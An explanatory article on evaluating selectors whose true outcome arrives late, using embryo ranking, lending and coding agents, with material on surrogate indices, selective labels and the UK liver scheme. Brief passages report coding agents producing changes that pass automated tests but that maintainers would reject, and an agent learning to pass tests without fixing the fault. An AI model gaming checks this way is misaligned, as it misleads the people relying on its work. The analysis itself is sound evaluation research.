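# Evaluating AI selection systems whose true outcome arrives years after the decision

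## Why a late outcome makes a selection system hard to evaluate

A selection system, or selector, is a model, a person or a rule that picks one or more options from a set. Fertility clinics use selectors for in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which embryologists fertilise eggs in a laboratory and a doctor places an embryo in the womb. For example, on the fifth day, a model scores images of a patient's five embryos and ranks them, and the clinic transfers the top-ranked one. The first result that matters to the patient, the birth of a child, comes about nine months later. Whether or not a child is born, the clinic does not learn what would have happened if it had transferred one of the other four embryos instead.

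Lenders choose borrowers years before the last repayment, and developers of AI agents may not see the faults in an agent's work until long after delivery. In both cases the *true outcome*, the result that the decision should improve, arrives too late to guide the design of the selector. Developers therefore build and judge selectors on a *proxy*, an early measure used in place of the true outcome. (Medicine and economics call it a surrogate.) Good scores on the proxy do not guarantee a better true outcome. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that some deployed systems fail to improve people's health, education or employment even though their models predict accurately on their training data.

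### Three running cases

Three cases recur throughout. Each has its own *choice set*, meaning the options available in one decision, and its own timetable of results.

| | Embryo | Loan | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice set | One patient's embryos | One month's applicants | Possible fixes for one software fault |
| At the decision | Image score on day 5 | Credit score | Tests pass, within minutes |
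| Weeks later | Pregnancy test, then scan | First payment | A reviewer accepts the change |
| Months later | Live birth | 90-day arrears | First repairs, if any |
| A year or more later | The child's health | Full repayment | The work is still sound |

Embryo selection has the best clinical records. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) tested iDAScore, a commercial model that scores time-lapse images of growing embryos, on patients who had about five usable day-5 embryos each. A blood test roughly 12 days after the transfer shows whether a pregnancy has begun, and an ultrasound scan at seven to nine weeks of pregnancy looks for a heartbeat. Birth follows months later, and the child's health takes years to show. For polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects to predict a child's later traits, the wait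 can run to decades. Human experts don't provide a reliable standard in the meantime. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) describes a study in which ten experienced embryologists each picked one embryo in 100 cases, and all ten agreed in only half of the cases.

Suppose the loan has a five-year term with monthly payments. The lender learns little from the first payment, which is due after a month. Many lenders consider a borrower in default at 90 days behind, which can't happen on this loan before about the fourth month. Full repayment comes at month 60, and a borrower who has paid on time for three years can still lose their job in the fourth year. By then the lender may well have replaced the model that approved the loan.

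A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that edits software with little supervision. Suppose it drafts several fixes for a bug and submits one. Automated tests finish in minutes, and a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) accepts or rejects the change, often within days. But the true outcome is whether the change is still sound a year later, which depends on the bugs and security holes it introduces and the upkeep it needs.

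Researchers have not agreed on how to measure that last stage. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether agents' code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long. It re-examined 854,139 lines of code under 88 combinations of measurement choices. For code from agents under human supervision, these choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For code from Devin, an agent that works autonomously, the choices determined whether it appeared to outlast human code. Survival is also an imperfect measure of soundness, since people rewrite good code to add features and leave some bad code alone because nobody runs it.

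### Four sources of error

An early proxy differs from the true outcome, so a selection system can score well on the proxy and still choose badly by the outcome. The risk is greater when more can happen between the two measurements.

*Predictive Ability of an Objective and Time-Saving Blastocyst Scoring Model* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports on 6,291 single-embryo transfers at a hospital in Wuhan. A scan found a heartbeat after 3,707 of them (58.9%), and 3,014 (47.9%) led to a live birth, so nearly one in five pregnancies with a heartbeat did not end in a live birth. The developers of the embryo-scoring model iDAScore trained it to predict the heartbeat. This did limited harm in the Wuhan data, where the live birth rate rose from 33.2% in the lowest-scoring group of embryos to 59.8% in the highest. Readers still have to check which outcome a headline figure refers to. Scientific American's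 *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* cites a review that put AI models at 81.5% accuracy and embryologists at 51%, and adds that this was accuracy for pregnancy, "not necessarily a live birth".

The agent case has the same gap at a later stage, because a reviewer's acceptance is also a proxy. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers accepted. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

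**Rejected options rarely have a recorded outcome.** Records usually hold results only for the options that earlier decision-makers chose, a problem statisticians call *selective labels*. Those options were chosen because they looked better, so their results are a poor guide to how the rejected ones would have done.

A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepted, so it can't check how well a new model predicts repayment for those it turned away. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this gap with a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the lender's choice. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable one, because a lender that picks applicants for their likely repayment already uses the characteristics that predict it. Retraining on the accepted cases can make matters worse.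 *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and every accepted applicant turns out well. Each round of retraining then pushes the model further in the same direction, and it can end up arbitrarily far from the model that complete records would support. Embryo records have the same gap, because clinics see outcomes only for the embryos they transfer. The iDAScore training data covered 115,832 embryos, but only 14,644 of them, about one in eight, had been transferred with a known result.

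**Recent cases have immature labels.** *Label maturity* is whether enough time has passed for a case's true outcome to be known. The newest cases are the least mature, but they most resemble the cases the system will evaluate next.

*Association between single euploid embryo transfer and pregnancy outcomes* (Qin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 144 transfers of embryos that had passed a chromosome test with 144 transfers of untested embryos. When follow-up closed, 31 transfers in the tested group and 11 in the untested group were too recent to have a known birth outcome. The comparison of birth rates therefore left out 22% of the tested group and 8% of the untested group.

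These gaps are not random, because good and bad results take different amounts of time to appear. Suppose a clinic makes 100 embryo transfers in a month and half lead to a negative pregnancy test. Two weeks later, the clinic knows the final result of only those 50 cases, all failures. If it leaves out the open cases, it will understate its recent birth rate. A lender can make the opposite error. Defaults start to appear in the fourth month, but full repayment takes five years, so if the lender counts every loan not yet in default as good, its newest loans will always look the safest.

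**The relation between proxy and outcome changes.** A proxy may track the true outcome less well than it did when developers checked it, because the selector, the options or the surrounding conditions have changed. This is called *proxy drift*.

Coding agents give an early-stage example. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to their own projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades changes with automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers, who approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. What a pass meant also changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass rate rose sharply, and so did the number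 of passing changes that maintainers rejected because the code did not do what it was meant to do. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the main progress was that changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

METR's study is weak evidence of a steady trend. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments seemed to widen by about ten percentage points a year, but the widening was no longer statistically significant when METR compared only the best models of their time. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study. METR also notes that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code.

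Drift is especially hard to deal with when recent cases don't have a final outcome yet. A lender who waits until loans are due to be fully repaid before checking whether early arrears still predict repayment will have made five more years of decisions by then.

### The basic tools

Most published results for selectors are given as an *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. For a later version of iDAScore, Dirican lists AUCs of 0.62 to 0.71, depending on the embryo's age in days. At 0.71, an embryo that succeeded scores higher than one that failed about 71 times in 100.

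That number usually comes from pooling the embryos of many patients, which can make a selector look better than it is. Imagine 100 transfers in younger women, of which 60 lead to a birth, and 100 in older women, of which 20 do. Suppose the score depends only on age group, with younger women scoring higher. If we pair every success with every failure, the success has the higher score in 50% of the pairs, the two tie in about 42%, and the failure scores higher in the remaining 8%. The AUC is 0.50 plus half of 0.42, or 0.71. Yet this score is useless for choosing among one patient's five embryos, because it gives them all the same value. The image model may well do better at that choice, but we can't tell from the pooled figure. The clinic needs *within-set accuracy*, the ability to rank the options inside one choice set. Maresca, D'Amato and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in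 Embryo Selection*, likewise put the clinical question as which embryo in a patient's own group should go first.

A model is well *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 60 in 100 embryos given a 60% chance of birth should lead to one. Halving every predicted probability would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. A clinic that only wants to rank embryos can still use a poorly calibrated model, but a lender who sets interest rates from the predicted risk of default needs the probabilities to be accurate.

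*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together along a straight line, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. People often cite it to defend a proxy, but it describes the cases in the data, and the mix of cases may change once a selector starts choosing on the proxy.

A *randomised trial* assigns each patient, applicant or task to a selector at random. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in their selector. A comparison of past records can rarely guarantee this.

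A *confidence interval* shows how much chance could have affected an estimate. Researchers construct a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repeated studies. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 software projects for about a year. It estimated that other people or agents changed or removed agent-written lines at 1.11 times the rate for human-written lines, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.45. The data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 15% lower to 45% higher, so they do not show that the two rates are equal. For changes that repaired faults, the ratio was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12, so the data fit poorly with equal rates.

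The width of an uncertainty interval depends on how many independent cases the data contain. A single edit often changes many lines in a project, so those lines aren't independent. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed people modifying Devin's code sooner than human code. That number fell to 3 when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

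*Statistical power* is the chance that a study of a given size will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. Researchers need very large studies to detect small differences between selectors. Illingworth and colleagues ran a trial of 1,066 women that could not establish that the model was at most five percentage points worse than embryologists. They estimated that a trial would need about 7,800 women to settle a difference as small as the one they saw. Late outcomes make such studies harder to run, since researchers must keep track of every participant until the result is in.

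### The order of the work

1. Fix the true outcome, the time horizon and the selector to compare against.
2. Test whether the proxy can stand in for the true outcome.
3. Estimate performance when only the chosen options have outcomes.
4. Replay past decisions using only what was known at the time.
5. Run a trial or a follow-up study.
6. Watch for proxy drift while the outcomes are still pending.
7. Extend the method to a child's long-run health, where the wait is longest.
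8. Decide whether to deploy before the outcome is known.
9. Apply the same methods to AI agents, from their early scores to the late consequences of their decisions.

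## Choosing the outcome, the horizon and the comparison

Before a team tests a selector, it has to decide whose outcome counts, by what date, whether to count per decision or per person, and which current practice to compare against. Different choices can reverse the conclusion about the same selector, so the team should write them down before looking at any results. For example, a fertility clinic might compare a patient's chance of a live birth within 18 months of egg collection when the model ranks her embryos with her chance when the clinic's embryologists rank them.

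Published AUCs for embryo models vary widely with the outcome their developers chose. Dirican lists STORK with an AUC above 0.98, but STORK was predicting the embryo's quality grade, which a laboratory can assign the same day. *A robust clinical-laboratory AI model for predicting cumulative live birth per oocyte* (Franco, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.70 for predicting implantation (the embryo attaching to the womb) or live birth.

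### Per transfer or per patient

Clinics usually freeze the embryos they don't transfer immediately, and thaw them one at a time if earlier transfers fail. Dirican argues that a better ranking then cannot change a patient's cumulative chance of a birth from the whole batch, because ranking changes the order of the transfers and she receives every viable embryo in the end.

Suppose a patient has three embryos with a 50%, a 30% and a 10% chance of leading to a birth, and that one transfer's result does not affect the next. The probability that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.315, so her cumulative chance of a birth is 68.5% whatever order they are transferred in.

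But the argument assumes that no patient gives up. IVF is expensive and exhausting, and some patients stop while they still have frozen embryos. The table compares the two extreme orders when everyone continues and when one patient in five stops after each failed transfer.

| | Best embryo first | Worst embryo first |
|---|---|---|
| Birth from the first transfer | 50% | 10% |
| Birth in the end, nobody stops | 68.5% | 68.5% |
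| Transfers per birth, nobody stops | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Birth in the end, one in five stops | 64.2% | 51.8% |

With drop-out, the order makes a difference of about 12 percentage points. The difference between a real model and a real embryologist would be much smaller because they would agree on many patients, but not necessarily zero.

The argument holds almost unchanged if some embryos die in thawing. If each embryo has the same small risk, the cumulative chance falls by the same amount in every order. The order matters only if the clinic transfers the first embryo fresh, because that one isn't thawed. In a series of 3,439 frozen transfers that Dirican cites, 99.5% of day-5 embryos survived thawing. At that rate, choosing the best embryo for the fresh transfer instead of the worst adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the cumulative chance in the example.

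A clinic can do more damage by using the score to decide which embryos to keep. If it discards the weakest of the three, the patient's cumulative chance drops from 68.5% to 65%.

Even when the cumulative chance of a birth stays fixed, a better ranking can shorten the time to pregnancy, reduce the number of transfers per birth and prevent miscarriages. Suppose embryo A has a 50% chance of birth and a 5% chance of miscarriage, and embryo B has 30% and 20%. Among 100 patients who each have two such embryos and continue until they have a child or run out of embryos, an average of 65 will have a birth whichever embryo is transferred first. They will have an average of 15 miscarriages if A is transferred first and 23.5 if B is. A clinic may well adopt a model for these benefits, but it should then name them as the outcome, which also determines what a trial has to measure.

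The argument does not apply to the other two running cases. A lender never returns to the applicants it refused. A maintainer stops at the first fix that looks acceptable, whether or not it is sound, so the order in which a coding agent submits its drafts can affect which one ends up in the software.

### What a cut-off date does

Default in the first 12 months is a convenient target for a lender's model because the outcome is known within a year. But the lender's profit depends on the whole loan. Suppose a five-year loan brings in £1,500 if it is repaid in full, loses £7,000 if the borrower defaults in the first year, and loses £3,000 if the borrower defaults later, after repaying part of the debt. In one group of applicants, 4% default in the first year and 2% later. In another, 2% default in the first year and 20% later. A model trained on 12-month default will rank the second group higher,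 although the average profit per loan is £1,070 in the first group and £430 in the second.

The horizon has had graver effects in the UK's system for allocating donated livers. In March 2018 the UK introduced a national scheme for livers from brain-dead donors, which make up about half of all donor livers. For most adults on the waiting list, the scheme ranks patients by a Transplant Benefit Score and offers the liver first to the patient with the highest score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with the liver on offer minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list.

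The designers had to choose a goal before they could choose a horizon. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possible goals, and a different patient would get the liver under each: the sickest, the one who would live longest after a transplant, or the one who would gain the most from a transplant. The designers chose the third, which the charity calls the hardest to check.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* how the five-year limit works against the young. Most groups of patients can expect to live for about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so the score depends mainly on how long they would live without one, and younger patients tend to live longer. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 2.5 of the next five years without a transplant, and a 65-year-old for one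 year. Their scores are 2 years and 3.5 years, so the older patient gets the liver. But if the younger patient would live for 30 years in all with a transplant and 3 without, and the older patient for 12 years with one and 1 without, their lifetime gains are 27 years and 11 years, and the younger patient would rank first.

The developers chose five years because they lacked longer follow-up data. A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the cap would understate the benefit to younger people. After the launch, a liver specialist told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three financial years, as Narayanan and colleagues report. Those transplants disprove the claim that younger patients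 could never get a liver this way, but the cap could still lower their scores.

Seven patient charities repeated the objection in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), their joint response to an official review of the scheme. They also quoted a finding that some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients in urgent need. They asked the reviewers to consider giving more weight to life-years beyond the fifth, now that more years of data are available.

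The scheme's managers had updated the score's estimates in October 2022, partly to correct a separate fault that had left cancer patients with few offers, but they kept the five-year limit. The 2025 review went further, recommending an appeals process, an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, and a score based on need that would include quality of life, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the report. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that implementation would begin.

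A longer horizon also favours some people over others. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, describes a 2008 proposal for allocating kidneys in the United States that would have maximised the life-years gained from transplants and consistently favoured younger recipients. Data can show how each horizon affects each age group, but the choice of horizon also depends on what people consider fair.

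### What the selector would replace

The natural comparison is with what the organisation would do without the selector. Liu and colleagues adopt the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this and note that the alternative is often a manual rule, such as priority for certain categories of people. An embryo model should be compared with the embryologists who now rank embryos at the same clinic, rather than with random selection, which nobody proposes. A lender should compare a new model with its current one at the same number of approvals, because any model can cut defaults by refusing more people. An elaborate scoring model that chooses among a coding agent's drafts should have to beat a simple rule, such as submitting the shortest fix that passes the tests.

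The liver scheme is hard to judge partly because its designers introduced the benefit score and national offering at the same time. Before 2018, regional systems offered livers according to the severity of disease. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new scheme saved more lives than the old system, but suspect that better assessment of need, national offering or both explain the gain. Comparing two national schemes, one using the old severity score and the other using the benefit score, would isolate the effect of the benefit score.

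Official monitoring cannot separate the two changes either. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died on the list or left it because they had become too ill within a year of joining, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The share has been between 6% and 12% in the periods since, some of which overlap with the pandemic. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. The review does not track survival beyond one year, although the score is meant to capture benefit over five years and the scheme's earliest recipients were more than five years past their transplant by 2025.

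### The gain from picking the best of several options

Once the team has fixed the outcome, it can use a short formula, derived below, to calculate the improvement to expect from a selector of a given accuracy. Take a choice set of *n* options. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true outcome among the options in one set, and let *r* be the within-set correlation between the selector's score and the true outcome.

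1. Express each option's score as *z*, its distance from the average score in standard deviations. If scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, in two dimensions), an option with score *z* has an expected outcome that is *r* × σ × *z* above average.
2. The selector takes the option with the highest *z*. Write Φ(x) for the chance that one standard normal draw falls below x. The largest of *n* independent draws falls below x with probability Φ(x) to the power *n*, and its mean follows from that distribution. Call this mean *m*. It is 0.564 for two options, 0.846 for three, 1.163 for five and 1.539 for ten.
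3. Putting the highest score into the first step gives the expected gain over a random pick:

gain = *r* × σ × *m*

With five embryos and a correlation of 0.3, the gain is 0.3 × 1.163 = 0.35 standard deviations. If the outcome were a test score that varied among one couple's possible children with a standard deviation of 10 points, the selected child would score 3.5 points higher on average than a randomly chosen one. With perfect selection, the gain would be 11.6 points. Doubling the number of embryos to ten raises the gain only from 3.5 to 4.6 points, while keeping five embryos and doubling the correlation to 0.6 raises it to 7.

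The gain over current practice is smaller. If embryologists already rank with a correlation of 0.25, a model with 0.30 improves on them by 0.05 × 1.163, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Advertising the full 0.35 standard deviations would credit the model with the gain the clinic already gets from its embryologists.

The formula depends on normality in two places. The values of *m* hold for normally distributed scores, and the first step needs a straight-line relation between score and expected outcome, even at the highest scores. Developers have the fewest cases at those scores, which are the ones a selector picks, and if the relation flattens there, the formula's estimate will be too high. The formula also fits continuous outcomes, such as profit or height, better than yes-or-no outcomes, such as a birth, for which it is only a rough guide.

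Both *r* and σ have to be estimated within the choice set. For genetic scores, researchers can get closer to the right correlation by comparing siblings. A correlation from the whole population is usually too high because it also reflects differences between families.

### How pooled accuracy misleads

In the earlier example of two age groups, a score reached a pooled AUC of 0.71 even though it gave every embryo from the same patient the same value. Pooling can also hide the fact that a model ranks each patient's embryos in the wrong order. In the following invented example, two patients have five embryos each, and we know how every embryo would turn out.

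| Order within patient | Patient aged 31: score | Result | Patient aged 42: score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | No birth | 0.30 | No birth |
| 2 | 0.78 | Birth | 0.28 | No birth |
| 3 | 0.76 | Birth | 0.26 | No birth |
| 4 | 0.74 | Birth | 0.24 | No birth |
| 5 | 0.72 | Birth | 0.22 | Birth |

Pooling the ten embryos gives five successes and five failures, so there are 25 pairs to compare. The success has the higher score in 16 of them, all of which compare a success from the younger patient with a failure from the older one. The pooled AUC is 16/25, or 0.64, which is within the range that developers report for real embryo models. But eight of the 25 pairs compare two embryos from the same patient, and the model ranks all eight wrongly, so for each woman it picks an embryo that fails. A random pick would succeed 80% of the time for the younger patient and 20% of the time for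 the older one.

The choice of benchmark can introduce the same mistake. Franco and colleagues built a model that predicts whether any embryo from one egg collection will lead to a birth. It uses facts such as the patient's age, a hormone level and the number of eggs, and it reached an AUC of 0.90 on 89 treatment cycles. They describe no separate test set, and the published error counts do not match the published error rates. They propose that any new embryo-selection technology be required to beat this model at predicting the same outcome.

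That is a sensible test for a tool that advises patients on whether to start or continue treatment, but a poor one for a selector. Apart from whether a transfer is fresh or frozen, the model's inputs are the same for all of a patient's embryos, so it has almost nothing to rank them by. A selector that ranked each patient's embryos perfectly but had no information about differences between patients would fail the test. The study also included only patients who had completed all their transfers, and by Dirican's argument, the order of those transfers could not have changed the cumulative result.

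To measure within-set accuracy, a clinic needs results for at least two embryos from the same patient. Its records hold few such pairs, because a woman whose first transfer leads to a birth may never come back for her second embryo.

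## Testing whether a proxy can stand in for the true outcome

A clinic that has fixed live birth as its outcome still sees pregnancies months before it sees births. Whether it can rely on them depends on which of three claims it needs to be true:

- The proxy predicts the outcome for individuals. Most patients with a pregnancy at eight weeks go on to have a child, and patients without one don't.
- An effect on the proxy predicts an effect on the outcome. If a new model raises the pregnancy rate by four percentage points, births rise by a predictable amount.
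- Choosing by the proxy gives the right choice. The model that produces more pregnancies is the one the clinic should adopt.

Evidence for individual prediction doesn't establish the other two. Past earnings help to predict later earnings, for example, but a training programme can't change what people earned before it began. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) deliberately uses past earnings as an example of a bad proxy. In a randomised trial with 445 people, a programme that started in 1976 raised 1978 earnings by $1,794. An estimate that used 1975 earnings as the proxy missed $1,645 of that increase.

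A proxy can also predict the effect of a change well even when it predicts individual cases badly. Meta has a model that immediately predicts how much revenue will remain after customers fail to pay, a figure that otherwise takes more than 60 days to settle. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *proxymate* that the model was too imprecise for individual cases. But individual errors largely averaged out, so across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the effect on predicted revenue accounted for 82% of the variation in the effect on actual revenue.

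Choosing the better of two models often doesn't require an accurate estimate of the gain. A proxy that overstates every gain by half still ranks them correctly. But if the better model costs more, the clinic also needs to know how large the gain is.

### More pregnancies and fewer births

Suppose a clinic compares its current selector with a new model, on 1,000 transfers each.

| | Current selector | New model |
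|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 500 (50%) | 540 (54%) |
| Share carried to birth | 80% | 73% |
| Births | 400 (40%) | 394 (39.4%) |

The new model produces more pregnancies but fewer births. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a proxy associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. Pregnancy is still an excellent predictor of birth for each patient under both selectors, because birth requires pregnancy. But a clinic with only its old records would multiply the new model's 54% pregnancy rate by the 80% of past pregnancies that led to birth. It would then expect births in 43.2% of transfers and report a gain of 3.2 percentage points, when the birth rate actually fell by 0.6 points.

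This could happen if developers trained the model on early pregnancies and it came to favour embryos that implant easily but often miscarry later, because the training would not penalise it for favouring those embryos.

A fall in the share of pregnancies that reach birth does not by itself mean harm, because a higher pregnancy rate can make up for it. With a pregnancy rate of 54%, the birth rate stays at 40% if 74.1% of pregnancies reach birth. If 76% do, the birth rate rises to 41%, even though the share reaching birth has fallen four points from 80%.

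### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out a condition under which a proxy can replace the outcome in a comparison of treatments. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, state it as follows. Let W be the treatment (here, which selector made the choice), S the proxy, Y the true outcome and X the characteristics recorded beforehand, such as age. Then W and Y must be independent given S and X:

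W ⊥ Y | S, X

The condition means that among patients with the same proxy result and the same characteristics, the chance of a birth is the same whichever selector chose the embryo. The example above breaks this condition, because a pregnant patient has an 80% chance of a birth under one selector and a 73% chance under the other. If those chances were equal, the selector that produced more pregnancies would also produce more births.

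The condition fails if the selector affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy. It can also fail without such a route, if a hidden factor influences both proxy and outcome. Chen gives a small algebraic example, adapted here to health. Suppose a patient's proxy equals her health, plus 1 if the new selector made the choice, and her outcome equals her proxy plus her health. The new selector then affects the outcome only through the proxy. If two patients both have a proxy of 2, the one under the new selector has health 1 and outcome 3, and the one under the old selector has health 2 and outcome 4. At the same proxy value, the new selector's patients have worse outcomes because they were less healthy and reached that value only with the selector's help.

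A clinic can test the condition only on cases where it knows which selector was used, the proxy result and the true outcome. It has no such cases yet for a new selector, because it is still waiting for the outcomes.

### The surrogate index

One proxy rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the true outcome built from early measures. The method needs experimental data that contain the treatment and the proxies, but not yet the true outcome. It also needs historical data that contain the proxies and the true outcome, but these need not show who received the treatment.

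1. In the historical data, estimate the expected outcome for each combination of proxies and characteristics. Call this function g(S, X).
2. Apply g to everyone in the experiment, using their own proxies and characteristics.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two groups:

estimated long-run effect = average of g(S, X) under the new treatment − average of g(S, X) under the old

This simple difference is enough in a randomised trial. Without randomisation, we have to compare people with the same X and average the differences over everyone in the experiment.

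Suppose a lender's old loans show that each payment missed in the first six months is associated with £600 less profit over the whole loan, and each extra £100 in the borrower's bank account at month six with £20 more profit. The lender then randomly assigns new applicants to its current model or a new one. By month six, borrowers the new model approves have missed 0.05 fewer payments on average and have £150 more in the bank than those the current model approves. The gain estimated from the index is 0.05 × £600 + 1.5 × £20, or £60 per loan.

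That figure is right only under three assumptions. First, there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning no unrecorded difference between the groups that affects their results. Random assignment takes care of this. Second, the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxies, which is Prentice's condition applied to all of them together. A model that favours borrowers who pay reliably for six months and default in year four would violate this assumption. Third, the relation between proxies and outcome is the same for the new loans as for the old ones, which a rise in interest rates could change. Athey and colleagues prove that no test on the two data sets can detect such violations, because neither contains treatment, proxies and outcome for the same people.

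Using more proxies can make the no-bypass assumption more believable. Athey and colleagues imagine an index that was built when advertisements were informative and predicts purchases from clicks on them. If a clickbait advertisement then attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, the index predicts sales that don't happen. Adding time spent on the website to the index would reduce the error. An index built on test results has the same problem when a coding agent learns to pass tests without fixing the fault.

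Extra proxies also help when each one is a noisy measure of what really matters. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, show that noise pulls the estimated long-run effect towards zero. In their simplest case, *k* proxies measure one hidden quantity with independent errors, and the index recovers this share of the true effect:

*k* × signal variance / (*k* × signal variance + noise variance)

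If signal and noise are equally large, one proxy recovers half the effect, five recover 83% and ten recover 91%. In simulations with several hidden quantities, picking the ten proxies that looked strongest did worst, because some looked strong by chance. Regression on all the proxies, with a penalty that keeps the weights small, did better. Neither approach helps with an effect that bypasses every proxy.

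Sometimes the historical records do show who received the treatment, as when other clinics have used a selector for years. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) gives a model for that situation. The model lets the treatment affect the outcome directly, but it requires that any hidden differences between treated and untreated people in the records work through the short-term outcomes. It can't be used for a selector that nobody has used before, because no such records exist.

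### Six quarters in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Researchers followed both groups for 36 quarters (nine years), over which the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points.

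Athey and colleagues tested whether they could have reached that answer from early data. They set aside Riverside's long-run results and built the index from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who in those places had received training. The proxies were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate by treating the average effect so far as the effect over all nine years.

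| Quarters of data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Nine-year result | 6.4 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was nearly double. The programme had moved people into jobs quickly, and the control group later caught up. The index allowed for this because the historical data showed how much of early employment usually lasts.

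The result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, and the six quarters of proxies made up a sixth of it. Lal and colleagues reran the exercise with a harder target, employment in the final year. Their penalised index came closer to the truth as they added more quarters and more kinds of measure, but they used 16 to 32 quarters rather than six. Six quarters is also a good stopping point only in hindsight. Someone working in real time would have seen the estimate climb from 1.1 to 4.2 to 6.1 without knowing where it would settle.

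Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of proxies, they found no sign that the treatment affected the outcome except through the proxies. But the relation between proxies and outcome was different in Riverside, where people ended up with employment 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early results. The estimated effect could still be accurate, because a gap that is the same for everyone lowers the treated and control groups equally and cancels out of the difference between them. It would not cancel if its size depended on the early results.

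If either assumption was dropped, six quarters of data could not show whether the effect was positive or negative. The effect could have been anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points without the no-bypass assumption, and from −7.6 to +19.4 without the carry-over assumption. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies, so that a new programme could use one of them.

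### Correcting the predictions with matured cases

A clinic in the middle of a trial usually has some final outcomes. *Prediction-powered inference*, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses those outcomes to correct the predictions. It closely resembles a method survey statisticians have used since the 1970s.

In the earlier example of two selectors with 1,000 transfers each, suppose that enough time has passed for a birth in 200 transfers from each group. By chance, these include 112 pregnancies under the new model and 98 under the current selector, so the new model looks better in this subset than it does overall.

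| | New model | Current selector | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted births, all 1,000 | 43.2% | 40.0% | +3.2 |
| Predicted births, 200 matured | 44.8% | 39.2% | +5.6 |
| Actual births, 200 matured | 41.0% | 39.0% | +2.0 |

1. Take a prediction from older records: an 80% chance of birth for a pregnant patient and zero for the rest.
2. Predict every case, matured or not. The new model appears to gain 3.2 points.
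3. Compare predictions with results in the matured cases. The prediction there was a gain of 5.6 points and the actual gain was 2.0, so the predictions favoured the new model by 3.6 points too much.
4. Subtract that error from the estimate for all cases: 3.2 − 3.6 = −0.4 points.

The true difference is −0.6, but the matured cases alone give an estimated gain of 2.0, and the predictions alone give 3.2. The combined estimate is closer to the true difference because the full sample corrects for the lucky draw of pregnancies and the matured cases correct for the 80% assumption.

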